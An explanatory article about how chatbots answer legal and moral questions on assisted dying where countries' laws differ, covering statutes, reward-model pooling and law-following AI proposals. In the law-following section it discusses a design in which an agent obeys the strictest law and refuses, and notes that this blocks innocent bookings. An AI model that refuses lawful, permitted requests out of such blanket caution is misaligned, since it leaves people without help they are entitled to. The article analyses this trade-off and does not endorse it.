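# How AI systems handle moral and legal questions on which jurisdictions disagree

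## Assisted dying and the three questions an AI system can be asked about it

People now routinely put moral and legal questions to AI systems, mostly to chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text of their own. On some of these questions, neighbouring countries have contradictory laws. A doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request can act lawfully in Amsterdam but would commit a serious crime in London. The same chatbot serves users in both cities, and it has learned from Dutch statutes, English judgments and many people's arguments that one or the other is wrong. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how such a system should answer. It is easier to study how it does answer, since anyone can ask the question and record the result.

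A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law on a matter, such as a country, a US state or an Australian state. A contested question is a moral or legal question on which jurisdictions' laws or prevailing opinions conflict, such as abortion or the limits of political speech. Assisted dying is an especially clear example because the statutes spell out their conditions in detail, and because three legislatures in Western Europe held decisive votes on it in 2026 and did not all vote the same way.

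### Two acts under one name

"Assisted dying" covers two acts, euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. *Factors Associated With Evolution of the Use of Medical Assistance in Dying* (Marcoux, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) defines euthanasia as a qualified health practitioner intentionally ending a patient's life by medical means at the patient's explicit request. In physician-assisted suicide, the practitioner supplies or prescribes the drugs and the patient takes them. Several legal systems treat the two differently because of who performs the last act. In Germany, for example, assisted suicide is lawful if the person decides freely, while killing on request is a crime. Stopping treatment that a patient refuses and giving strong pain relief that may shorten life as a side effect are separate matters. German law allows both, according to *Sterbehilfe international und die Debatte in Deutschland*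 (Lewitzka and Petzold, 2026), a review of the law and practice of several countries.

Marcoux and colleagues counted more than 25 jurisdictions in 12 countries that allowed one or both acts by June 2025. *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* (Corbet and Petrequin, 2026) cites estimates that about 300 million people live where some form of assisted dying is available. Most of the world's population therefore lives under laws that provide for neither.

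### The law in December 2026

The Netherlands has the oldest national statute on euthanasia, in force since 2002. The patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, a second doctor must give an independent opinion, and the doctor must carry out the procedure to medical standards. The patient does not have to be dying. Lewitzka and Petzold report that the Dutch review committees registered 9,958 cases in 2024, including 427 involving dementia and 219 in which the suffering was mainly psychiatric. A doctor may act on a written directive from a patient who has since lost the capacity to decide, and a child of twelve can qualify with a parent's consent.

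Canada's federal law started out narrower in 2016, and a 2021 amendment, Bill C-7, opened the procedure to some people whose death was not "reasonably foreseeable". Doctors there mostly give an injection. Assisted deaths rose from 0.7% of all deaths in the first full year to 4.7% in 2023, Marcoux and colleagues report, and in Quebec they reached 7.3% in the year to March 2024. These figures do not show whether the law is a good one. Supporters cite this kind of growth as evidence of unmet need, and opponents cite it as evidence that a safeguard is failing.

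Oregon permits only assisted suicide. A doctor may prescribe a lethal drug to an adult with a terminal illness and no more than six months to live, but the patient must take it themselves. Switzerland also requires patients to administer the drug themselves, but has almost none of Oregon's other conditions. Article 115 of its criminal code, in force since 1942, punishes help with suicide only if the helper's motive is selfish. It sets no requirement about illness or life expectancy. Guidelines from the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences set out when doctors may take part, and private associations organise most of the practice. One of them, Dignitas, accepts people from abroad, in recent years mostly from France, the United Kingdom and Italy.

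France has just legislated. The National Assembly passed its bill by 291 votes to 241 on 15 July 2026, and the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), sets five conditions, all of which a person must meet:

- be at least eighteen;
- be a French national or a settled, lawful resident;
- have a serious and incurable condition that threatens life and has reached an advanced or terminal phase;
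- suffer from that condition in a way that treatment does not relieve, or that the person finds unbearable after declining or stopping treatment;
- be able to express a free and informed will.

Under the French law, psychological suffering alone never qualifies a patient for assisted dying. Patients take the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it. The law took effect on 20 August, but it cannot be applied until the government issues decrees on the procedure, the supervisory commission and the information system, according to *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), by the legal service of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, expected that to happen in 2027.

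England and Wales still forbid assisted dying. The Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. The offence carries a maximum sentence of fourteen years and is complete even if nobody dies. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, under the policy set out in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Suicide* (2010). A bill to let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel, failed in the House of Commons on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270. An almost identical bill had passed there the year before with a majority of 23 and then stalled in the House of Lords, according to Pylas's Associated Press report, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

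The Scottish Parliament backed the principle of an assisted dying bill by 70 votes to 56 in May 2025 but rejected the final text by 69 to 57 in March 2026, according to its *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* page.

Doctors' opinions also differ between countries. Mroz and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' preferences for their own end of life*, asked physicians in several countries to imagine themselves as the patient and rate the options. In the cancer scenario, 37.9% of those in Italy rated euthanasia a good or very good option, against 80.8% of those in Belgium, where it has been legal since 2002. More than a third of the Italian doctors therefore favoured for themselves something their own law prohibits, and roughly a fifth of the Belgian doctors did not rate it as a good option, so a doctor's country is only a rough guide to the doctor's opinion. The survey covers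 only what doctors would want for themselves. A doctor may want the option personally and still think it unwise to legalise it, or refuse to provide it to anyone else.

### Three requests in one message

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My father has motor neurone disease and wants to die before he can no longer speak. Can I help him? Would it be wrong? And will you write to the clinic in Switzerland for us?" This person is asking three questions: what the local law is, whether assisted dying is right, and whether the system will help.

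The answer to "Can I help him?" depends on where the family lives, which the message doesn't say. In London, a son or daughter who helps may be committing an offence, though prosecutors might decide against a charge. In Amsterdam, the statute protects a doctor who meets its criteria but doesn't protect relatives, so the useful answer is that the father should speak to his doctor. In Oregon, he would have to wait until doctors expected him to die within six months, and by then he might be unable to take the drug himself. In Lyon, he might meet all five conditions, but no doctor can yet act on his request. In Zurich, a relative who helps without a selfish motive commits no crime. None of these answers is a matter of opinion, and a system that gives the Dutch answer to a family in London makes an error that could have criminal consequences. The fact that the message is in English hardly narrows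 down the location, since people write in English from all of these places.

The law does not settle the question "Would it be wrong?", even for the people who live under it. In England, 270 legislators had just voted to change the law. Liam McArthur, who introduced the Scottish bill, argued from autonomy and dignity that a dying adult should not face a prolonged and painful death as the only possibility. The objections raised at Westminster fall into two groups that are easily confused. The first concerns safeguards. Zubir Ahmed, a cancer surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons that when he has to judge whether a patient has six months left, "I am as often wrong as I am right". Others feared that relatives would put pressure on vulnerable people. A differently drafted law might meet some of these objections. The Dutch statute, for example, has no six-month test, though an opponent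 would be unlikely to see that as an improvement. Redrafting would not answer the second kind of objection, such as that of Archbishop Richard Moth, who leads the Catholic Church in England and Wales and called the bill "wrong in principle".

A system can answer the moral question with a verdict that the act is permitted or forbidden, right or wrong, or it can describe the debate without giving a verdict. The British government came close to the second approach in its summary of the *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), where it declared itself neutral on the principle of assisted dying but accepted a duty to make sure that any law Parliament passed would work.

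Unlike the legal and moral questions, the request for the letter requires the system to do something, and its willingness to help need not follow from its answers to the other two. French law recognises this distinction for people. It makes assisted dying a right but also gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists a conscience clause, so a pharmacist may accept that a request is lawful and still decline to prepare the drug. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, added that the head of a private institution may refuse to have the procedure on the premises if it plainly conflicts with the institution's mission, provided that other institutions can meet local needs. Similarly, a chatbot may state the law correctly, give no moral verdict and write the letter, or it may give a favourable verdict and refuse to write it.

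Much depends on the kind of help requested. Explaining a clinic's admission rules is very different from naming a lethal dose, and drafting a letter to the clinic falls somewhere in between. Apart from the law on assisted dying, developers have reason to be cautious because a few lines of text may not be enough to distinguish a family with a settled plan from a person in a suicidal crisis. A friend in London who drafted the letter might be assisting a suicide under the 1961 Act. It is much less clear how far that offence would apply to a company whose software drafted it.

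Keeping the requests apart matters when interpreting test results. A model's refusal to write the letter does not show whether it can explain Article 115 correctly, and a model with a perfect score on comparative law may still give the family in London a moral verdict that most of their neighbours would reject.

### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in stages, and a view about assisted dying can enter at any of them.

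In the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. The developer collects a corpus, the body of text or labelled examples from which a system learns, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar this way, along with a good deal of law and moral argument. Nobody has to label a sentence as current law, repealed law or what the writer wishes the law were, so the model can distinguish these only by the wording and the surrounding text. At the end of this stage, it can continue a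 Dutch medical guideline or a campaign leaflet against euthanasia with equal fluency, but it has no settled habit of answering questions.

The model learns that habit in the next stage. People write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. For part of this work, the developer can write down principles, and people or another model judge answers against them. If the principles don't cover assisted dying, raters rely on their own sense of a good answer, which the law where they live may influence.

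The last stage usually involves no training. An operator, the business or public body that offers the model to users, places instructions ahead of the user's message. A Dutch hospital might tell the model to explain the national procedure in full, and a homework service for schools might tell it to avoid the subject. The operator can also supply the user's country or connect the model to a search engine. These instructions can change the answer completely without changing the model's parameters.

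For the legal question, the date the training corpus ends can matter as much as anything that follows. A model whose corpus ended in the summer of 2025 would have learned that the House of Commons had passed an assisted dying bill, that the Scottish Parliament had approved one in principle, and that France was still debating. Someone who used that to predict the following year would have wrongly expected change in Britain. The model cannot find this out without a search tool or a newer corpus.

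### Five views of how a system ought to answer

None of these stages settles what the answer should be, and there are five competing views. The first is that an AI system should follow local law, so what it tells the family and what it will do depend largely on where they live. The second is that it should apply the same human rights everywhere, although the European Court of Human Rights leaves states considerable latitude on assisted dying. The third is that it should set out the range of reasonable positions without taking a side. The fourth is that it should answer according to the values of the user's community, which may be more permissive or stricter than the law there. The fifth is that, because any one moral position may be mistaken, the system should weigh rival moral views against one another or defer to a decision that people reach collectively.

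## What a system learns from laws and moral judgements that contradict each other

Each of these views prescribes how a system should answer, but a developer starts with a system that has already learned something from Dutch statutes, English judgments and the opinions of its raters. Researchers call inferring what people or institutions value from such examples value learning. The method is fairly uncontroversial when the examples agree, but when they contradict each other, some step in the training has to resolve the contradiction, and often nobody chose that step with the contradiction in mind.

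### Early systems trained on moral judgements

One early approach was to remove the contradictions before training. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. For one part of it, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote short scenarios in which the narrator either does something clearly wrong or does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

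The contributors to ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the researchers avoided asking them about divisive topics, giving "mercy killing" as an example. That made sense for a test that needs correct answers, but it means that a model trained on ETHICS can learn that breaking into a building is wrong but not how Dutch and English law differ on euthanasia. The model will still give a verdict on euthanasia, because the task has no label for "people disagree about this".

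Hendrycks and colleagues did test whether models could recognise disagreement, using about 1,000 scenarios that had split the forum's voters. When one of these was paired with a clear-cut scenario, the three models were less certain about the contentious one between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. Separately, annotators in India matched the dataset's commonsense labels 93.9% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary error, but some may reflect where the annotators lived, even after heavy filtering for agreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of the same type, also leaves out examples with split evaluations, so neither dataset records what its population argues about.

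Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, received more than four million queries from the public. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements from earlier datasets, including ETHICS. Users typed in a situation and received a label (good, discretionary or bad) with a short phrase. Delphi responded "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" to killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" to killing a bear to please a child.

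The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), presents Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. On unseen examples, Delphi matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The crowd was mostly educated, white and American, so the figure does not show how well Delphi would match people elsewhere. Delphi labelled kissing someone on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it also answered "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Delphi was not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

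In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires about morality, reworded to fit its input. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above loyalty and authority. Psychologists find a similar emphasis on autonomy among younger Americans, and Fraser and colleagues had predicted that Delphi's moral views would resemble those of its annotators.

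The most thorough criticism came from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that such a model at best reproduces what a poll of one population would have found at one time. Averaging many guesses at the weight of an ox works because the ox has a true weight, whereas an average of moral opinions may reproduce a majority's prejudice, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think, because a system that outputs "it's wrong" is telling someone how to act. A description can record that people disagree, but a single set of verdicts built from their conflicting judgements will contradict itself.

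This last objection is the most serious one for contested questions. Jiang and colleagues partly answer the point about prejudice by proposing to add explicit moral rules that correct the crowd's judgements. But "most of our American raters would call this wrong" is a factual statement, and Delphi's format kept only the word "wrong".

A system can hide a disagreement even when the developer doesn't filter it out of the training data. Suppose the developer keeps the split labels, and 55 out of 100 raters say an act is permitted while 45 say it is forbidden. Training pushes the model towards accurate probabilities, so a well-trained model assigns about 55% to "permitted". But if the system prints only its most probable label, it prints "permitted" every time, and the output no longer shows that the raters disagreed.

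### How a reward model pools its raters

Chatbot developers rely less on labels like these than on comparisons between answers, from which the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers a to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer with a one-point lead should win about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Under this formula, a 55–45 split implies that the two answers are almost equally good and that raters are a little erratic. But the scores would be the same if every rater were certain and the split arose because they lived under different laws.

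Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the model, such as the rater's country or income. They imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and give low ratings to answers about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the subject out. This slightly benefits many users but deprives a few of the information they most need.

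Their main theorem is that when context is hidden, the scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the predictions, so each option's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must be in the same order as the actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from one set of options, and a model that can give any option any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

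Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of when the law should allow assisted dying. Answer A allows it only for terminal illness, B allows it for unbearable suffering, and C bans it. The 55% of raters who come from one jurisdiction all rank the answers B, A, C. The 45% who come from the other all rank them A, C, B, so they prefer a ban to the broader law.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
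|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, terminal illness only | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| B, unbearable suffering | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| C, ban | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

The pooled model ranks A first because nobody ranks it last, although a majority prefers B to A and a majority prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every rival head to head. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the table gives scores of about 0.53 for A, 0 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that 63% of raters prefer A to B, but only 45% do.

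The next stage of training can magnify the error. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the language model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 makes the model produce A 55% of the time, B 33% and C 12%. With a β of 5, it produces A 93% of the time and B 7%, even though A is the first choice of the smaller group of raters, 45% of the total.

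Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and a restrictive law that everyone can tolerate might be a decent compromise if all these people had to share one law. But they don't have to, and a user in the first jurisdiction gets an answer that neither their law nor their neighbours would give. *AllotNet* (2026) warns, in connection with judgements from many cultures about humanitarian aid, that pooling can even produce a rule that nobody wanted. If three equal groups each favour a different law and all rank the same fourth option second, the fourth option wins under Borda count.

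The result also depends on how often raters see each answer. If they rarely saw the ban, A would lose the advantage it gets from beating the ban so easily. In this example, B overtakes A once the ban makes up less than a tenth of the candidate answers, even if nobody's opinion changes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the first group pretended to prefer a ban to A, the averages would be 55% for B, 50% for C and 45% for A, so B, the law the group wanted, would win.

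Not every developer pools votes in this way. Many first reduce each comparison to its majority winner, and Halpern and colleagues show that the scores then rank options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, B comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the standard method follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. So an engineer might choose how to prepare the data in order to reduce noise, and that choice can determine which country's law the chatbot favours. One proposed remedy is to let people choose the pooling rule collectively.

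No rule for combining raters' comparisons can recover how much each rater cares, because a rater who is dying and a rater with a mild opinion each supply one comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average benefit. They don't see this as purely a defect, since a method that gave full weight to the strongest feelings could let a small group of extremists control the result.

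### Telling the model where the rater lives

If the developer records each rater's jurisdiction and gives it to the reward model, that part of the context is no longer hidden, and the model can learn a separate set of scores for each place. In the example, it returns B for the first group and A for the second, which matches what the raters in each group said. *AllotNet* applies the same idea, using several sets of weights and a component that chooses among them based on recorded facts about the person judging.

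The example works because everyone within each jurisdiction agrees, but real populations are divided. The Italian doctors surveyed by Mroz and colleagues, for example, were split over euthanasia. The label "Italy" would pool their views, and the Borda problem would return on a smaller scale.

Checking only the overall percentage can miss such errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50%.

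Forced choices hide another kind of disagreement, where people accept more than one answer. Malaysians can reasonably date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. However, the participants accepted about 65% of all the answers, and at that rate three people judging independently would produce a figure of roughly 80% by chance. The study shows how often people find several answers acceptable, but the 79% figure is little evidence of cultural differences.

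Sometimes the developer has no record of where raters live. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. When they trained it on only one kind of judgement, the text of the answers accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. On the combined data this fell to 53%. A developer can therefore use the method to detect that raters are applying different standards, but not to identify those standards or establish that they differ by jurisdiction.

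### What statutes, rulings and opinions each teach

A language model learns mostly from its training corpus and only a little from raters. It learns different things from the legal and ethical texts in that corpus.

A statute sets out a rule and its conditions in exact words, so a model can learn the five conditions of the French act from its text. The text cannot show how French doctors will interpret "unbearable", and a copy may not indicate that no doctor can apply the act yet.

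Court rulings show how a rule applies to particular facts, and usually why. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares precedent with training data because judges extend patterns from earlier cases to new ones, turning to values such as justice or fairness when a pattern supports several answers. The comparison fits common-law systems such as England's better than Dutch or Swiss law, where earlier rulings are less strictly binding. Judges also know which courts they must follow, but a model that learns to predict text gets no such ranking with its corpus. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case that ended the federal right to abortion in the United States, the majority and the dissenters disagreed about how far precedent bound them. Both opinions appear in the same document and use the same vocabulary, but only the majority's has legal force. The corpus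 also still contains decades of rulings that affirmed the old right.

Rulings also give a skewed picture of how the law is applied, because they cover only cases that reach a court. When English prosecutors decide not to charge someone who helped a relative to die, there is no judgment for a model to learn from. A corpus of English rulings could therefore make such prosecutions look more common than they are.

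A model learns the arguments about assisted dying, and the words people use to make them, from editorials, sermons, campaign leaflets and forum posts. These texts are the main source for the moral question, but they come only from people who chose to write, and they often state a wish as though it were a fact. Someone who writes "Everyone has the right to die with dignity" could be describing Swiss law or demanding a change in English law.

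Ethical datasets such as ETHICS and Delphi's training data consist of judgements made on request, so it is easier to tell whose they are. But they can also fail to separate different kinds of rule or advice. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is presumably medical advice and the second a religious rule, and neither is a law.

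A statute is evidence that a legislature passed it, sometimes narrowly, but it doesn't show that the law is right. If nine of the members of parliament who voted against the English bill in September 2026 had voted for it, the bill would have survived, but the arguments about autonomy and safeguards would have been no stronger or weaker. A model that treated the statute book as a moral guide would have to change its verdict on assisted dying whenever a few legislators' votes changed the law, and would have to hold opposite verdicts in London and Amsterdam. Hendrycks and colleagues make the general point that a legal act is not necessarily one a machine should carry out.

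Models can pick up some of this distinction from wording. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that particular groups have particular human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned that people describe the world and their hopes for it differently. That helps only when writers mark the difference, and many people writing about contested rights do not.

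### Whose text counts for more

Language models learn from text, and some countries produce much more of it than others. Suppose a corpus contains nine passages about places that forbid euthanasia for every one about a place that allows it. A model that has learned these proportions will give "illegal" a much higher probability than "legal" when completing "euthanasia is", regardless of how many people live in each place or which side has the better argument. Naming the Netherlands in the question should correct this if the corpus contains enough Dutch law for the model to have learned it. For users in small jurisdictions, the model's default answer therefore comes from somewhere else, and the model has had fewer examples from which to learn the right one.

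Language doesn't reliably separate jurisdictions either. French-language writing on euthanasia covers Belgium and Quebec, where doctors already perform it, and includes decades of text from France that predates its 2026 act. Publishers can deliberately shift the balance of a model's training data further, as when state media add large amounts of material to it.

Evidence about the size of these effects is mostly indirect. Chua and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that multilingual models can give answers closer to those typical of English-speaking cultures even when the question is in another language, and that training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency. Chua's group attributes it partly to gaps in the corpus and partly to the pooling of ratings.

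The corpus and the ratings can also interact, because raters usually compare answers written by a language model. If a corpus full of prohibitions leads the model to draft "ban it" more often, that option will appear in more comparisons. In the example of the three laws, a share of just over a tenth is enough to move the pooled model from B to A, even though no rater ranked the ban first.

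## The view that AI should follow the law of the place

A training corpus contains both Dutch statutes and English judgments, with nothing to show which of them binds the person asking. One way to settle this is to have the system follow the law of the place, so that it obeys English law in London and Dutch law in Amsterdam. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed this idea mainly for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel as well as answering questions.

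### Why the law and not the developer's values

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start with an agent that reliably does what its user intends. Some users intend to commit crimes, and an agent that served them regardless would be what they call an "AI henchman". So the agent needs limits that the user cannot remove. If the developer chooses those limits, they reflect the values of a few companies' staff, which leads to distrust. Google faced such distrust in early 2024, when its Gemini image generator, tuned to show a range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse.

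O'Keefe and colleagues would take the limits from the law instead. Their main argument is that law is more legitimate than any company's list of values, because in a republic elected representatives make it and independent courts can check it. They also argue that law is easier to find and apply than ethics. People broadly agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and rulings, and a court can settle a disagreement about what a statute means but not about whether assisted dying is wrong.

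The argument is strong here. Someone who wanted the English bill to pass in September 2026 may think the Commons was wrong and still object to a foreign company training its agents as if it had voted the other way. A French opponent of assisted dying could also accept that an agent should not obstruct patients who meet the new law's five conditions.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Courts do not currently treat an AI system as a person with duties, so one option Kolt and colleagues describe is for the system to obey the rules that would apply if it were human. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an agent's conduct will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status.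 O'Keefe and colleagues go further and want legislatures to impose duties on agents directly. Hernandez Delgado (2025) is otherwise critical of their proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, but considers direct duties feasible because Spanish claimants can already sue investment funds that are not legal persons.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound". A system that obeys every statute may still treat people badly, because the law leaves much of life unregulated, and other methods have to cover the rest. Kolt and colleagues also value the law's ability to change. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard for the agent changes too, and the developer does not have to rewrite a list of values, although someone still has to update the agent's legal sources.

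The proposal's supporters also do not want agents to obey every rule. O'Keefe and colleagues care far more about laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They are most confident about agents working for governments, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and are unsure what to require of private companies before they release an agent. A commenter on an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That may be true of the law against murder. On assisted dying, people's preferences conflict, so an instruction to follow the law would change what the agent does.

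### What a developer would have to decide

Kolt and colleagues list five decisions that a developer must make before an AI can be told to "follow the law": which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law to include, which method of interpretation to use, how much assurance of compliance to require, and how to enforce it. Suppose a terminally ill man in London asks an agent to arrange his journey to the Swiss association Dignitas. Even if everyone agrees that English law applies, the other four decisions affect what happens.

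The choice of areas matters because different areas of law can conflict. Under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, the agent should carry out the man's instructions, but criminal law may forbid it from doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues put criminal law first, so the agent is loyal to its user only within legal limits.

Different methods of interpretation can also give different answers. A textualist goes by the plain meaning of the words, and a plane ticket to Zurich is arguably "capable of" assisting a suicide. A purposivist asks what Parliament wanted to prevent. There is an argument for excluding the case of a man with a long-settled plan if the aim was to stop people putting pressure on the vulnerable, but not if it was to prevent suicide as such.

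The developer might accept an agent that complies nearly all the time or demand a formal guarantee. A guarantee is hard to imagine here, because other passengers take the same flight on holiday and the agent has no information about the man's purpose unless he mentions it. Stricter attempts to rule out every unlawful booking will make the agent refuse more innocent trips to Zurich.

Enforcement can rely on technical measures, such as training and filters, or on legal sanctions after an offence. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that sanctions are enough, because an agent's offences may be hard to detect. They propose testing agents before governments deploy them, and they suggest that agents might refuse to deal with other agents that lack a certificate of lawful conduct. The infrastructure for such checks is incomplete. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), current protocols can establish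 that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. The association in Zurich could receive the agent's message and be unable to tell which country's law the agent was following.

A developer also has to decide how strictly the agent should comply. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. English law on assisted suicide allows leniency, since prosecutors can decide not to bring charges. An agent that refused every request for help with an assisted suicide would be stricter than the officials who enforce the statute.

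*Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent should predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribes, hidden evidence or a pardon. This ties the agent to a human authority and discourages eccentric readings of the law. But predicting the ruling doesn't account for the prosecutor, who may decide not to bring the case. The developer would have to specify whether "the law" means the statute, the likely ruling or the usual practice, which may differ for this family.

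### Arranging a journey from London to Zurich

Choosing the jurisdiction is harder still. Kolt and colleagues mention the location of the system's operations, its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people its actions affect. These can be in different countries, as when an agent developed by a German company runs on a server in the Netherlands.

Under the law of the user, the agent probably refuses. A friend in London who knew the purpose of the trip and booked it might be assisting a suicide, and here the agent takes the friend's place. The man could make the same booking himself without committing this offence, which covers only help with another person's suicide. Following the user's law fits the argument from legitimacy best, because he can vote for or against the people who make it. But the agent has to know where he is. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data and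 account information, which can conflict. If he sends the message during a holiday in Geneva, his location data will point to Switzerland and his account information to England.

German law, the law of the developer, allows assisted suicide if the person decides freely. If the agent can establish that he has, it makes the booking. Applying the developer's law everywhere would be convenient for the company, since it could build one agent for the whole world. But the man in London has no vote in German elections, and neither do the company's other users outside Germany. The argument that law is more legitimate than a developer's values is much weaker when the law is that of the developer's home country.

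Applying the law of the server's location gives a less predictable result. The Dutch euthanasia statute protects only doctors, so the Netherlands might forbid this help even though its law is known for being permissive. The operator might also move the work to a data centre in Zurich when the Dutch one is busy, so the answer could change between two messages. The location of a computer seems irrelevant to how this man may die.

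Applying the law of the place of the act, though it sounds more sensible, could lead to any of three countries' laws, depending on which act counts. If it is the death, Swiss law applies, and Article 115 punishes help only when the motive is selfish. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent treated as if it were human, because it is unclear what the agent's motive would be, or whether a booking fee would make the company's motive selfish. O'Keefe and colleagues and Kolt and colleagues both list legal concepts that refer to a person's state of mind among the unsolved problems. If the relevant act is the booking, English law could apply because the man gave the instruction in London, and the English offence can be complete even if nobody dies. Dutch law could also apply, because the software made the booking in the Netherlands.

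A cautious developer might tell the agent to comply with all these laws. The agent would then always follow the strictest one, and so would refuse. This minimises the risk of breaking any law, but it lets one country's prohibition override another's decision to permit something, as can also happen with speech restrictions.

### What conflict-of-laws rules offer

Courts have long used rules called conflict of laws, or private international law, to choose which law applies to disputes that involve several jurisdictions. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that which court has authority to hear a case is a separate question from which country's law governs it. A court in one country can therefore decide a contract or accident claim under another country's law.

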